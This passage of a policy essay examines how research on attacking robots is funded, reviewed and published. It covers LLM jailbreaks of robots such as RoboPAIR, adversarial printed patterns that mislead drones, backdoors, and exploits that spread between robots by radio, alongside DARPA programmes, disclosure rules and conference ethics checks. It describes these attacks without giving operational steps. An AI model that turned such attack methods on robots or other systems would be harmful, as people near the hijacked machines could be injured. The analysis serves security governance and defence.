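Self-spreading harm is the most important feature. One infected laboratory worker could start an outbreak on another continent without meaning to. Most attacks on robots need an attacker to choose and reach each target. A flaw in a maker's cloud service can expose hundreds of thousands of robots at once, but the attack still goes through a service that the maker can correct or shut down. Only Case B has something like contagion, and the mathematics of epidemics applies to it:

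$$R = R_0(1-p)$$

Here *R*₀ is the average number of other robots that one hijacked robot would take over if none of them had the update, and *p* is the share that have it. Spread dies out when *R* is below 1, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/*R*₀. Nobody has measured *R*₀ for a robot attack, but invented values show how much the required share depends on the setting. If *R*₀ is 1.5, as it might be for robots in scattered houses, just over a third of them need the update. If it is 3, just over two-thirds need it, and if it is 20, as it might be in a warehouse, just over 95% do.

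Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people need a vaccine. The two cases are similar, but a robot attack spreads only among compatible robots, and only within radio range unless a hijacked robot moves. Patrol robots and drones travel, so they could carry an attack further than robot vacuum cleaners could.

### Can anyone undo the damage?

Nobody can recall a published method, whether it is for altering a virus or hijacking a robot. But a method that works on human lungs stays useful to an attacker for much longer than one that works on robots, because owners can switch off their robots, makers can update them, and after some years most of the vulnerable ones will be scrap. The Case C algorithm stays useful longer than a single flaw because it can search new robots for new jailbreaks, and a Case D object works as long as developers keep building on the same image-processing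 networks.

The injuries are permanent in either case, and a later update to a hijacked robot does not help a child it has already hurt. But the damage from the robot has a limit, whereas a pandemic keeps infecting people long after the laboratory has closed.

### Danger inside the laboratory

Much of the worry about research that alters viruses is that an accident could cause a pandemic, even if the team never published anything. GAO found broad agreement that such research carries safety and security risks, but no source it reviewed identified an outbreak that the research had definitely caused. Most of GAO's eight experts named no such outbreak, though one believed beyond reasonable doubt that gain-of-function research had caused Covid, and another considered a laboratory accident possible.

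Robot experiments can injure people too. The Jeep demonstration put other drivers at risk on a public road, and a humanoid's arms could hit anyone standing beside it during a test. These dangers are mostly local, so ordinary safety rules can deal with them. Case B is again the exception, because the attack being tested could spread to a neighbour's robot of the same kind. A precedent from ordinary computing is the program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It copied itself, spread much faster than he intended, and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, a large part of the internet at the time.

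Containing a radio attack is much easier than containing a virus. A metal-lined room blocks the signal, and a researcher can limit the test program to robots with particular serial numbers. Olivier Laflamme needed only two robots in one room to study whether an attack could spread between Unitree G1 EDUs. Someone should still insist on these precautions, but that doesn't require a national review body.

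### Who can do the work, and who pays for it?

Work on the most dangerous pathogens needs special laboratories, trained staff and samples that few people may possess, and inspectors know where most of these laboratories are. Research on attacking robots has no such limits. Testers using Alias Robotics' AI agent found dozens of flaws in robots that anyone can buy, and making a Case D object takes a computer and a printer. A rule that closed the few laboratories able to alter H5N1 safely could end almost all of that work, but a similar rule for robots would mostly stop the people who obey it.

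The American government has a lot of influence over biology because so much academic research depends on NIH money. The 2026 policy makes good use of this influence by attaching duties to everything a university does in the life sciences, including privately funded projects. Many of the people who find flaws in robots (Cases A and B) work for security firms or on their own, and some earn bounties from manufacturers, so threatening to withdraw grants would not affect those who have none. The threat would affect more of the work in Cases C and D, since universities do much of it, but not work at foreign universities without American grants.

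The exemption for computational biology shows the risk of copying the rules too closely. A virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so it is reasonable to wait until then to require review. But the code for a jailbreak algorithm may be all an attacker needs. Copying the biology policy directly would therefore leave Case C largely unregulated, yet might require review for testing the same code on a real robot in a safe laboratory.

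### Is there a fix?

A new pathogen may have no vaccine or treatment, and developing one takes months at best. A maker can usually write a fix for the flaws in Cases A and B in weeks, though some makers don't bother. In the Unitree case that came closest to contagion, a change to the company's cloud service blocked the demonstrated attack before Laflamme published, and nothing comparable exists for influenza.

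Case D is closer to the virus in this one respect, because retraining a robot's model has given only partial protection against printed patterns. But the patterns don't copy themselves or move from robot to robot, and they mostly make a robot fail at a task. The case that does spread has a fix, so none of the four both spreads and lacks a fix, the combination that makes an altered virus so frightening.

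Scientists also consider whether a treatment exists when deciding which biological research needs special rules. The tuberculosis projects seemed a poor choice for such rules partly because antibiotics work against the disease. By the same standard, it would be strange to list research on a robot flaw as research of concern if the flaw can be repaired and the manufacturer is responsive.

### How far the comparison goes

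The analogy to gain-of-function research is strongest for robots that people may own in a few years. Suppose millions of humanoids from one company share a flaw that spreads by radio, and the company has shut down or ignores reports of the flaw. Fixing the robots through the cloud may be impossible, many owners won't install an update, and the first person to use the attack could injure people in many places before anyone understands what is happening. A review of whether researchers needed to build working attack code would come too late if they had already published it.

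Reviewers could ask early on whether the team has to demonstrate spread at all, or whether hijacking one robot would persuade the maker. Three of the four projects that officials referred under the 2017 framework went ahead in a changed form, which suggests that such a question needn't end a project. A narrow rule might also affect very few people. I think this is a good argument for planning Case B experiments carefully, though four projects are too few to show that the reviews made anyone safer.

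One argument against the analogy is that gain-of-function research can create a danger that didn't exist before. Fouchier and Kawaoka made viruses with an ability the originals lacked. A researcher who finds a flaw in a robot hasn't made it less secure, because the flaw was there when the customer bought it. Defenders of the H5N1 work answer that nature might produce the same mutations, but that is only a possibility, while the robot's flaw already exists. Planting a backdoor does create a new danger, but researchers can do that in their own copy of a model.

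The benefits differ as well. Nearly all of GAO's experts agreed that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Research on attacking robots leads to fixes much more directly, because a maker can't deliberately repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and the report describing the attack usually shows where to start.

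Delay therefore does more harm than in a field where the danger begins with the experiment. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, a 90-day review before work on a flaw could start would add between about 900 and 14,500 robot-months of exposure, depending on how quickly attackers find the flaw. The December database already holds 255 robot-specific flaws, while the American committee for pandemic pathogens received four referrals in almost eight years. A committee designed for so few cases would have to ignore nearly all robot research or delay a great many repairs.

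## How does defence money shape what is studied and published?

Governments can delay research on attacking robots by reviewing it and influence it by funding it. In the acknowledgements of the RoboPAIR paper, for example, Robey and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for three grants. They also thank the Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) alliance, which the Army Research Laboratory funds.

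### What the army paid for

DCIST develops teams of robots that can work together with little human control. Georgia Tech's *Army Grant Supports Development of Intelligent, Adaptive and Resilient Robot Teams* reports that the laboratory awarded $27 million over five years to an alliance led by the University of Pennsylvania. It gives hostage rescue, information gathering after terrorist attacks or disasters, and humanitarian missions as examples of how the robots could be used. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* describes a more military aim: to make teams of robots and soldiers more effective against threats and to provide "technical and operational superiority".

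The acknowledgement shows that army money supported the RoboPAIR work, but not how much, or whether anyone in the army asked for a jailbreak. The award number suggests that the grant dates from 2017, when nobody was steering robots with large language models, so a jailbreak can't have been part of the original plan. The army could have encouraged the idea later, but if it had hoped to use the attack against Chinese robots, it probably wouldn't have wanted the team to send a draft to Unitree. Most likely, the army was funding general robotics research at Pennsylvania, and some of the researchers there became interested in jailbreaks.

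### Who pays for other attack research?

*CHAI* (2025) describes printed signs whose text misleads drones and vehicles that use language models to interpret what they see. In simulation, one sign got a drone to choose an unsafe roof for an emergency landing in 92% of runs. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for part of the work, and so did a transport security centre funded by the US Department of Transportation.

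*FlyTrap* (2025) presents a patterned umbrella that draws a drone programmed to follow someone close enough to catch or crash. All three commercial drones the team tested were vulnerable, and the team told both manufacturers before publishing. The National Science Foundation and NASA paid for the work.

In Spain, Mayoral-Vilches wrote a doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), while working at Alias Robotics. A grant to the company under the SEGRES project partly funded the thesis.

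| Work | Military sponsor named | Other sponsors named |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Army Research Laboratory | National Science Foundation, a university centre |
| *CHAI* | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Department of Transportation centre |
| *FlyTrap* | None | National Science Foundation, NASA |
| *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* | None | SEGRES grant to Alias Robotics |

Two of the three American works therefore had both military and civilian funding. Four works are too few to estimate how common this is, and none of them comes from China, where researchers also publish attacks on robots.

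The sponsor is also a poor guide to an attack's military value. FlyTrap is one of the two works with no military sponsor, yet an army would have an obvious use for an attack that brings down a drone following a soldier.

Published papers can't show the whole effect of defence money, because if a military sponsor keeps a result secret, there is no paper or funding acknowledgement to count. A survey of funding statements will therefore make military sponsors look more open than they are.

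Civilian money also comes with restrictions. On 22 December 2025, a US law began to bar most federal grants from paying to buy or operate Chinese-made drones. This is probably why the FlyTrap team states that it finished its drone experiments before that date. The law exempts a few departments, including Defense, for certain cybersecurity and counter-drone research. An American university may now find it easier to study attacks on a popular Chinese drone with defence money than with a civilian grant.

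### Two reasons for an army to pay

Armies want to protect their own robots from attack and to be able to defeat an opponent's. Matt Turek, a senior official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, said the agency's mission is to "prevent and create strategic surprise" (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

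An experiment that finds a weakness in a robot can help an army protect its own robots or attack an enemy's. The army has to tell the people who build its robots about the weakness if it wants them protected, but it has to keep the enemy from finding out if it wants to use the weakness in an attack. It can't easily do both when the two sides use the same drones or build on the same openly available models.

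DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme funded defences. In *GARD*, DARPA explains that attacks on learned models were becoming more complex and more effective against countermeasures, while needing less and less knowledge of the target. According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, existing defences were weak because they were poorly tested and focused on one attack at a time. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found much the same fault in defences for language models.

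DARPA (2021) announced that its GARD programme was releasing a testbed, datasets and software that anyone could use to check whether a defence worked. Some of the programme's algorithms came from work with researchers at Google, and the Pentagon's AI office also received the tools. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's last year.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays for attacks on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the US military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* describes a plan to build a team to carry out these attacks. Researchers have shown many such attacks in controlled conditions, but nobody has shown how well they work on a battlefield. DARPA quotes the programme's manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that soldiers "deserve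 to know the AI they're using is secure".

DARPA told companies considering applying, in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), that the programme is interested in finding vulnerabilities but "is not interested in defense". The attackers will tell the builders of the tested machines what they found, but making those machines more robust is outside the programme. Asked whether ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones would be in scope, DARPA replied that they certainly would. It expects the results to go to organisations including US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations on computer networks.

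DARPA's SABER programme covers printed patterns and poisoned training data, but not attacks on large language models, so a new attack like RoboPAIR would not qualify. A physical object that confuses many robots (Case D) would fit very well, especially since DARPA prefers attacks that work on a variety of systems. At least one defence programme therefore funds attacks on the kind of flaw that is hardest to repair, without funding the repair.

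SABER appears to be a small programme, judging by public figures. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and DARPA warned applicants that the budget was limited.

### The money for stopping drones

Military spending on countering drones is far larger. The Pentagon sought $3.1 billion for counter-drone systems in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that the Trump administration asked for more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons together for fiscal 2027. That included $21 billion for a category that combines counter-drone technology with munitions and advanced aircraft, so the counter-drone share isn't clear.

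Congress may approve much less. A Senate committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That total isn't directly comparable with the administration's request, because the administration asked for some of its defence money through separate legislation.

Research is a small part of this spending. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D* reported that the task force requested $580.3 million for research, development and testing in fiscal 2027. Most familiar ways to stop a drone, such as jamming its radio, catching it in a net or shooting it down, don't involve deceiving an AI model. The published totals don't show how much money goes to attacks that do.

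That share could grow because an army facing drones that steer themselves with a camera has more reason to study how to deceive the camera or the model behind it. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and these drones need no link. This is an inference from how the machines work, and no budget document confirms it. If it is right, the spread of embodied AI in war will increase military demand for the kind of research that universities now publish freely.

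### When can a military sponsor stop a paper?

US policy starts from NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985. Officials were worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American laboratories. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should nevertheless stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. Otherwise, it can restrict the research only where a statute allows it. "Fundamental research" means much the same in the directive as in export law.

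NSDD-189 gives universities considerable protection because it requires a formal decision to keep research secret. An official who is merely uneasy about a paper can't demand changes to it. Later administrations of both parties reaffirmed the policy, and in 2010 the Pentagon told its staff to apply it to most university research funded from its basic and applied research budgets. But the directive is a presidential policy, not a law, so a president could withdraw it. It also protects research only if the sponsor and the university treat the work as fundamental from the start.

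A sponsor can avoid that protection through the contract. A standard Pentagon clause bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without written approval, unless the information is already public or a contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. A robotics laboratory's freedom to publish therefore depends on the terms it signs. An army grant for fundamental research may leave it as free as a civilian grant would, while a contract with this clause requires review before publication.

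DARPA classes SABER as "non-fundamental research" and must approve any paper before it is submitted. People at the test events need a security clearance, and universities must keep students who aren't US citizens away from the classified parts. A laboratory that accepts such a veto over publication can also lose its exemption from export law. Many American universities refuse these terms on campus, and some do restricted work in separate laboratories instead.

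The RoboPAIR team published a complete attack with army funding, while a SABER team could do similar work with a printed pattern and never be allowed to describe it. The contract terms are therefore a better guide to openness than whether the sponsor is military. Papers name their sponsors but seldom include those terms.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) predict in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that military demand will bring more publication review and redaction to AI research generally. They want universities to be open about their military-funded AI work and to decide how much overlap with weapons research they will accept. SABER offers limited support for the prediction, because its restrictions apply to people who choose to sign the contract. Restrictions that spread to civilian work the military merely found useful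 would be more worrying.

### When a government keeps a flaw

When the US government discovers or buys a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, agencies have to decide whether to report it or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. They use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.

An agency submits the flaw, and other agencies with an interest in it argue for telling the manufacturer or for keeping it secret. A board with members from intelligence, defence and civilian departments decides. It considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is to the government. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year. According to an official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws through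 this process in 2023, but the report didn't include the number it kept secret.

The charter fits ordinary software much better than robots. It excludes devices designed without security features and the misuse of a device's normal features. A robot that anyone on its Wi-Fi can steer without a password might fall under the first exclusion, and a jailbreak might fall under the second. The agencies could still choose to report such weaknesses, but the process might not require them to consider doing so.

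Keeping a flaw secret also puts robot owners at greater risk. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots, other attackers get about a third more robot-months of opportunity if the government tells nobody than if it quietly tells the maker. This is true whether those attackers are slow or fast to find the flaw. The calculation leaves out anything the government does with the flaw.

Exploits that a government keeps secret can be stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before unknown people published the NSA's exploit. In May, criminals or state hackers used the exploit to spread the WannaCry program, which disabled computers in British hospitals. Many owners hadn't installed the fix. Robot owners are often even slower to install fixes, so a stolen exploit for a robot could stay useful for a long time.

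### China's 48-hour rule

China's 2021 rules on software flaws require makers to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules encourage independent researchers to report to the state too, but don't require it. A government can use such reports to warn people and to press a slow company for a repair, which would be useful in a field where many makers ignore private warnings.

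The state also learns about the flaw while most owners are still exposed. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that other government bodies can access the reports, including one linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but those hackers have other ways to find flaws, so neither finding proves that they took any particular flaw from the reports.

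This matters a great deal for robots because Unitree and DJI are Chinese companies. A researcher who privately warns either of them should assume that the Chinese government will know within days. Unitree knew of the flaws in the G1 EDU by 6 August 2026, when it paid Laflamme his bounty, and he published three weeks later. If the company followed the rule, officials had at least that long to study the attack before the public heard of it. There is no public evidence that they used it. Coordinated disclosure is still the best way to get such a robot repaired, but owners who worry about Chinese intelligence can't count on the flaw staying secret until it is published.

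An American agency can keep a flaw secret from the manufacturer for years, so nobody repairs it. In China, the manufacturer knows about the flaw and can start a repair at once, but the state may be able to exploit it until owners install the update.

### Europe opens civilian funds

The European Union has traditionally funded civilian and military research separately. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, generally pays only for work with a civilian purpose, though the results may turn out to have military uses. The European Defence Fund pays for military projects. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed letting Horizon Europe's successor, due to begin in 2028, support dual-use work as well.

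Governing research on attacking robots as dual-use could bring more money to robot security, since a defence against hijacking is useful to both hospitals and armies. It could also bring publication restrictions to laboratories that have never had them. The proposal alone doesn't make any paper secret, and which of these effects follows will depend mostly on the grant terms.

Funders can also encourage caution without secrecy. Righetti and Boulanin note that some funders may require roboticists to assess the possible consequences of their work, and that roboticists otherwise have no incentive to assess the risk before putting software online. Their paper was partly supported by an EU decision on promoting responsible AI for peace and security. Their sponsor therefore had an interest in the subject, as an army has in attacks, and it is fair to apply the same caution to both sponsors.

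### Does the money favour attacks over repairs?

SABER is the clearest evidence that defence money can steer research towards attacks, since DARPA explicitly excluded work on countering them. GARD is the clearest evidence that it can also support research on protection. Public money was probably necessary for much of what GARD released, because a company has little reason to pay for a testbed that its competitors can use for free. The known budgets don't show whether DARPA favours attack or protection, because GARD's $10 million was one year's request for a whole programme and BAE's $3.9 million is one company's contract.

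The published papers suggest that military money isn't the main reason attacks get so much attention. The CHAI team, which had Air Force support, suggests several kinds of defence but leaves them to future work. The FlyTrap team, which had only civilian sponsors, also leaves others to develop a defence fast enough for a drone in flight. Two papers are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if researchers preferred studying attacks regardless of who funded the work. The RoboPAIR team is an encouraging exception because it followed its attack with RoboGuard, the defence that Ravichandran and colleagues tested on a real robot.

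Academic prestige is a likely reason for the preference. Robey and colleagues present RoboPAIR as the first algorithm of its kind, the CHAI team describes "a fundamentally new attack vector", and the FlyTrap team presents the first systematic study of its subject. Conferences reward new results, and it is easier to be first with an attack than with a repair, because an attack needs to work only once to make a good demonstration and a convincing defence has to survive many attempts to break it. This does not require bad faith, and researchers may sincerely believe that an alarming result will help.

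Bounties reward a more useful result, a report that the manufacturer can act on. But they are small and uneven. The known payments by Unitree and DJI came to tens of thousands of dollars at most, while companies that buy exploits for government customers have advertised millions for a way into a phone. There is little public sign of a similar market for robots yet, but if one developed, a researcher who found a serious flaw could earn far more by selling it secretly than by helping to fix it. Robot makers' bounties also tend to cover flaws in particular products (Cases A and B), which leaves fewer rewards for work on jailbreak algorithms and objects that confuse robots.

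Security firms have a commercial reason to publish attacks, because frightening demonstrations advertise their services. In the preface to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches writes that "the best defense is indeed a good offense" and that his aim was to enable an AI to hack robots better than any human. Alias Robotics, which benefited from the grant, sells protection against such attacks. The firm's findings may be correct, and some have prompted useful publicity, but it gains more from a dramatic attack than from a quiet repair. Buyers should want someone with no such interest to check how serious a flaw is, as the FDA did for pacemakers.

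## What checks on this research exist already, and do they work?

A university team that studies attacks on robots already has to satisfy ethics boards, funders, conference reviewers and others who gain nothing from a dramatic result. Most of them check for problems other than misuse.

Suppose a robotics group at a German university wants to build an algorithm that jailbreaks home robots from several makers (Case C). It applies for EU funding, plans to publish at a security conference, and while working finds an ordinary flaw in one maker's cloud service (Case A). A check on this project is useful if it covers the danger, if the people running it understand robots and security, and if they can change what the team does. The table lists the checks in roughly the order the group meets them and rates each on these three points.

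| Check | Does it cover misuse of the attack? | Expertise | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Rarely | Little in security | Strong, over experiments on people |
| EU ethics review | Yes, if someone spots the risk | Varies | Strong, before the grant starts |
| German committee on security-relevant research | Yes | Varies | Mostly advisory |
| Security conference | Partly | Strong | Can reject the paper |
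| Robotics conference | Hardly | Strong on robots | Can reject the paper |
| National vulnerability coordinator | Yes, for flaws in products | Strong on software | Persuasion and publicity |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | At present, only flaws already in criminal use | Strong on software | Binding on makers, not researchers |

### University ethics boards

Ethics boards protect people who take part in research. A board will want to see the German group's plan if the group asks families to live with its robots, but it may never hear of the project if the group attacks the robots in an empty laboratory. Under American federal rules, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. A board that follows these rules can consider whether a test robot might hit a volunteer, but not whether a stranger might use the published method to make a robot injure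 someone.

Boards can also fail to recognize that an experiment involves people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty changes to the developers of the Linux kernel from anonymous email addresses to test whether the developers would catch the flaws. The developers accepted none of the three faulty changes. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper, and its reviewers ranked it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it, according to the conference's account, IEEE S&P (2021).

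The conference sent the researchers to their university's ethics board only after people objected to the paper, which the researchers had advertised in November 2020. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, although the study depended on deceiving the developers. The conference kept the paper. After new protests in April 2021, the conference reviewed the case again and found that the board had received too little detail. It also concluded that the researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less risk, by testing on a simulated project. The researchers withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it.

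In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim head of research, said the line between people in a social network and a computer network "is blurred", according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021).

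Public criticism stopped a paper that the board and the reviewers had let through, but only after the experiment was over. A board would probably notice a person standing next to a humanoid robot more easily than a developer receiving an email. But better boards would still not have judged the danger of publishing, because the dispute in Minnesota was about how the team ran its experiment.

### The funder's questions

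Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment that covers topics such as human participants, personal data, animals and AI. In its guidance, the European Commission also tells applicants to consider whether someone could misuse their results, and suggests precautions such as publishing only part of them. Independent experts examine proposals that raise serious issues, and the Commission can write conditions into the grant or refuse it.

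In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suggest that assessing risk at the start of research could reduce the need to restrict publication later. They note that this is difficult because much AI research produces general abilities whose uses nobody can list in advance.

The self-assessment depends heavily on what applicants think to declare. The German group could honestly describe its project as testing the safety of home robots, and a reviewer with no background in security might ask nothing further. Projects also change after they are funded. The reviewers of the original army grant behind RoboPAIR, for example, probably did not foresee a jailbreak.

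Companies that pay for their own research don't face a funder's questions, but some review it internally. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a Google statement that it reviews the risk of abuse before making research available. Internal reviewers may know the technology better than anyone, but they work for the company, and the research might make its products look bad.

### Germany's committees

Many German universities and research institutes have something closer to a dual-use review. Their committees for the ethics of security-relevant research consider possible misuse in any discipline. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, says its joint committee with the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, has supported them since February 2015. Their remit clearly covers research on finding weaknesses in software, since the Leopoldina's *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung* (2022) gives it as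 an example alongside research on what makes viruses infectious.

The joint committee calls research "of concern" if someone could misuse it directly and the damage could be considerable. Working code for a jailbreak algorithm would meet the first condition. The second would depend on the robot, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

Between 2016 and 2023, people brought 124 cases to Germany's local committees, and only nine received a wholly negative verdict, according to the science news service idw. That is about 16 cases a year across all disciplines, so robots and AI can account for only some of them. More than 100 German institutions have a committee or a named contact person, so each handled roughly one case in eight years. A committee that hears so few cases will find it hard to build up expertise in robot security or any other field.

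The nine negative verdicts don't show how much influence the committees have, because a committee can also persuade a team to change its plans, though it usually can't require changes. Lengauer (2022), a chair of the Joint Committee of DFG and Leopoldina, describes the committees as advisory and says that responsibility for a particular case should normally stay with the institution. The Joint Committee publishes a guide for them with ways of reducing a project's risks, model statutes revised in December 2025, and questions for judging a project, which a committee could use in its first robot case.

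### Conference rules

Reviewers at security conferences are the most likely to understand a robot attack. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of these conferences. All six could reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only two, USENIX Security and the conference that had accepted the Minnesota paper, always required a separate ethics section. USENIX Security also wanted authors to say how they had reduced each risk or to list any remaining risks. None of the six required every paper to discuss dual use.

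After the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P announced an ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of their technical merit. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, draws on interviews with 20 security researchers and a study of conference rules going back to 1998. It reports that in practice such committees only make recommendations, and the conference chairs decide. Only seven of the 20 researchers reported any training in ethics.

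Conferences can enforce a rule. When USENIX Security first made ethics sections compulsory, in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of the papers in that round, mostly because the section was missing. But this only checked that researchers had done the paperwork, and a dangerous paper with a well-written section would have passed. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that more rules would lead researchers to have AI write their ethics sections.

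For its 2027 conference, USENIX Security strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still consider the ethics of every paper and may reject it on those grounds. The rules on openness are firmer. Authors must explain how to get their code and data or why they can't share them, and acceptance depends on releasing whatever can be made public. They may cite "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold something. The German group would therefore have to justify withholding its algorithm, but could release it without writing about the danger.

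Robotics conferences pay even less attention to misuse. *Important Information on Technical Papers*, for ICRA 2027, the field's flagship conference, covers length, anonymity and the use of AI in writing, but not misuse or the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The *Call for Papers* for Robotics: Science and Systems has a rule against harming human participants, animals or the environment during the research. It also treats failure to release promised code as a violation. An author who promised code in the first draft and later realised that it was dangerous would have to break that rule or ask for an exception to withhold it.

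CoRL, a robot learning conference, requires papers to include a limitations section, where authors should admit how their methods fail. That section might reveal a weakness, but it doesn't have to cover who could exploit it. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has a code of ethics that covers the wider effects of research on society, so a paper on attacking a robot's model could get more scrutiny there than at a robotics conference.

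A paper rejected by a conference can still appear online. The preprint server where much of this research first appears checks that submissions are scholarly and original, but its published examples of reasons for refusing a paper don't include danger to the public. Once it has announced a paper, it considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to submit it. A conference reviewer may therefore spot a serious risk months after the paper became public.

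The websites that host code have more power over working exploits. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed an exploit for Microsoft's email server while attackers were using the flaw. After researchers protested, GitHub changed its rules to allow dual-use security research, but kept the right to restrict code that is contributing to ongoing attacks. The restriction covers researchers who never approach a university or a conference. But it applies only once an attack has started, and by then people who want the code may already have copied it.

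### What researchers do in practice

Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers, from 2023 to 2026, on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. Half of the papers released the agent's code or its attack prompts. None of the papers studied robots, but anyone who has such an agent can point it at a new target, as with a jailbreak algorithm.

| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Did not (27 papers) |
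|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Took a concrete step against misuse | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Took such a step or gave defenders general advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

Researchers who released code acknowledged the danger more often than those who didn't, and were as likely to do something concrete about it, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are the careless ones. But the difference in acknowledgment was seven papers, which could be chance in a sample this small. The 27 papers that released no code are also a mixed group. Four withheld or restricted their code for safety, which was the only concrete step anyone in that group took, and the other 23 didn't mention whether the code was available.

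Of all 54 papers, 57% acknowledged dual use and 15% reported a concrete step to address it, but 91% described precautions within the experiment itself, such as running the agent in a sealed system. Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. The RoboPAIR team did unusually well by comparison, sending its findings to robot makers and AI companies before publishing.

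Happe and Cito could score only what the papers reported, so some teams may have taken precautions they didn't write down. Most of the papers also came out before the 2026 conference rules, so they can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito are sceptical, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harm without preventing any. The rules might still help a little. A team that has to write down who could misuse its algorithm may think again about releasing it, and reviewers can hold the team to what it wrote.

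### Release rules that go further

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, made a more deliberate decision about what to release from its jailbreak benchmark. It tested eight language models with 12 known kinds of jailbreak, which raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to about 19%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* which parts of the work they released.

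The researchers published the methods, the scoring rules, the broad types of attack and each model's overall result. They withheld the exact prompts, the templates, the code and the list of attacks. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

The team treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each kind of harm by its worst realistic outcome instead of its typical one. It asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether attackers lack information or something else, such as materials. That last question is useful for robots because the answer depends on the attack. Publishing a way to hijack a fleet of robots over the internet could matter a great deal, because the method may be all an attacker lacks. A paper gives little help to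 someone who wants to hurt one person with a robot, since they can buy one.

Under similar rules, the German group would publish its success rates and explain why the robots obeyed, but share the algorithm only with robot makers and trusted laboratories. This would suit Cases C and D well.

This example may not generalize. MLCommons used jailbreaks that other people had already found, so it gave up little by keeping its own versions secret. It also wanted to prevent developers from training their models to pass the test. A university team that kept a new attack secret would lose some of the credit for it, and would lack a consortium's staff and contacts to help it decide whom to trust. MLCommons also wrote these rules for itself, and nobody else has to follow them.

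### After the group finds a flaw

Different checks apply to the flaw in the cloud service. The group can report it to the maker or to a national coordinator, a public body that passes reports to manufacturers and helps to agree a publication date. EU law requires every member state to name one. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States normally publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

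Coordinators have the right expertise for Case A, can reach a maker that ignores strangers, and are useful when one flaw affects many companies. But they can't order a repair. INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60, for example, went unanswered. The jailbreak algorithm would be harder for them to handle, because the robot maker, the supplier of its language model and the developer of any safety filter could each say the fix was someone else's job.

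A bounty gives the group a reason to report privately, and the maker can refuse to pay if the group discloses the attack before the maker agrees to publication. Bounties, too, are best suited to ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered separate rewards for certain jailbreaks of their models, but a robot maker that pays to use one of those models may offer nothing for an attack that makes the robot misbehave.

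### The Cyber Resilience Act

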